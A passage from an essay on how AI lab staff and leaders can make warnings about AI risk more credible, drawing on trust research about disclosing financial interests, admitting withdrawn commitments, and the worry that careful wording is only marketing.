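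Saying that the decision is hard may help a little. The psychologist David Pizarro told The Cornell Daily Sun (2016) that people are "less mistrusting" of someone who reports having agonised over such a sacrifice, though in his own study the gain in trust wasn't statistically significant. A leader who agonises over the risk can say so, but she shouldn't expect that to replace the testers.

### Disclosing a financial interest

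Experiments suggest that disclosing an interest usually reduces trust. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, gave hospital clinicians a description of an invented antidepressant study. Clinicians told that the lead researcher had several conflicts of interest found the study about 31% less credible than those told the researcher had none, and were less likely to recommend the drug. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* describes other experiments with the same pattern, in which larger interests reduced trust more.

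The effect can be small. In experiments on scientific disputes, *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* found that a critic's vested interest made people trust the criticized scientist only slightly more (d = 0.15). This increase appeared only among participants who knew more about science.

Hiding a financial interest, such as shares, is still a bad idea, even for a speaker who cares only about her reputation. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* reports that attacks on a scientist's conflict of interest changed people's attitudes to the scientist's claim, while accusations of sloppiness or poor education didn't. An opponent who discovers the shares will use them against her. Lab employees can hardly hide their interest, because charts like Simon Fraser University's already mark who builds the systems.

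The experiments don't show how best to word a disclosure, so this advice rests on argument. The speaker should say what she owns, roughly how much it matters to her, and which way it might push her. The direction matters in AI because some listeners think talk of extinction raises a lab's value, while others think it invites regulation that would lower it. An employee could write: "I own shares in this company, and they're worth more than my house. You may think this warning will raise their price. I expect the law I'm asking for to lower it." She should put the disclosure beside the warning, so that people who read only the warning will see it.

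Coxon forfeiting his Anthropic shares is the best real example of giving up an interest instead of just declaring it, though a full disclosure would also mention his OpenAI shares.

A personal stake seems to work differently from money. *When research is me-search* describes an experiment in which laypeople trusted a researcher more when she disclosed that the problem she studied affected her personally (d = 0.33). A lab leader might be tempted to mention that her children would die in the catastrophe too. Her children are a real reason for her to be careful, but they don't cancel the incentive from her shares in the company, so she should mention both or neither.

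### Admitting that a commitment has changed

Advice on changing a pledge applies from the time the speaker makes it. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, found that people treat a moral stance as a stronger commitment than a pragmatic one, and call leaders who abandon it hypocrites. The scenarios involved politicians who changed their minds on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Kreps told the University of Utah that leaders who take moral stances look inspiring at first but "end up looking worse if they change their minds". Kellogg Insight describes a related finding that the more certain a person had sounded, the more hypocritical a reversal looks.

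A lab that has adopted a rule for practical reasons should give those reasons from the start. Honesty requires this anyway, and the experiments suggest it is also prudent. If a lab says "it would be wrong ever to do this", people admire it at first, but the statement hurts its reputation if it later does the thing.

Speakers who change a commitment should say so plainly before the old version would have prevented them from doing something. They should state the old promise, the new one, the reason for the change, and who is worse off because of it. A lab might write: "In 2024 we promised to stop training if our security fell behind. We have withdrawn that promise because we don't expect our rivals to stop. The change also saves us money. Some of you joined us because of the old promise, and we would understand if you left." The lab should avoid saying it "updated" the promise, because readers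 would have to compare two documents to find out what changed.

Under a similar rule, American intelligence analysts must explain how a new judgement differs from their earlier ones and what new information or reasoning led to it. In *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, the philosopher Fritz (2023) gives a reason to think such explanations could work. He argues that the studies of politicians left out details people normally use to tell a sincere change of mind from pandering, and that leaders can supply them.

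Anthropic's open withdrawal of its promise to pause is the closest real case, and it brought the company some thanks as well as distrust. A company that clearly admits such a change avoids accusations of hiding it, but people who relied on the promise have still lost it.

### Whether better wording is only better marketing

There is a good case for ignoring all this advice. Clumsiness is some evidence of sincerity, since people who are trying to manage an audience usually do it better. Many people took Hubinger's post for marketing even though no sensible press office would have written it, and they would have been more suspicious of a careful paragraph that got its dates and conditions right.

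Guides for speakers make it reasonable to suspect that someone is following a script. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public*, written for supporters of its campaign, advises them to "appear calm and reasonable" and to acknowledge a sceptic's point before leading into the core messages. Anyone who has read it may think a speaker is following a script when the speaker is only being polite. Dishonest speakers can also follow the advice once it is public.

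This objection is right about tone. A frightened researcher has no reason to appear calm, and she should keep her own words, including the exclamation marks. But the revisions above mostly add details that make a speaker's false claims easier to expose, such as a date, a condition that others can watch for, a promise to publish again in January, or a tester who can contradict her. A dishonest lab can copy the sentence about government testers, but reporters can call the testers to check it. People also accused Hubinger of marketing even though his wording was clumsy.

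A speaker who isn't sure whether she is explaining or selling can imagine publishing her first draft next to the final version, with the reason for every change. A reason she would be embarrassed to publish suggests she is selling. For example, if a reporter had asked for the number, she would be embarrassed to admit that she cut the 10% because it tested badly, but not that she added the year because people kept getting it wrong.

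Some listeners will dismiss even the testers as public relations, and no wording will persuade them. Their objection is correct about a lab that has accepted no limits. The leader of such a lab should keep her current wording, because a more careful version would make the company sound more restrained than it is.
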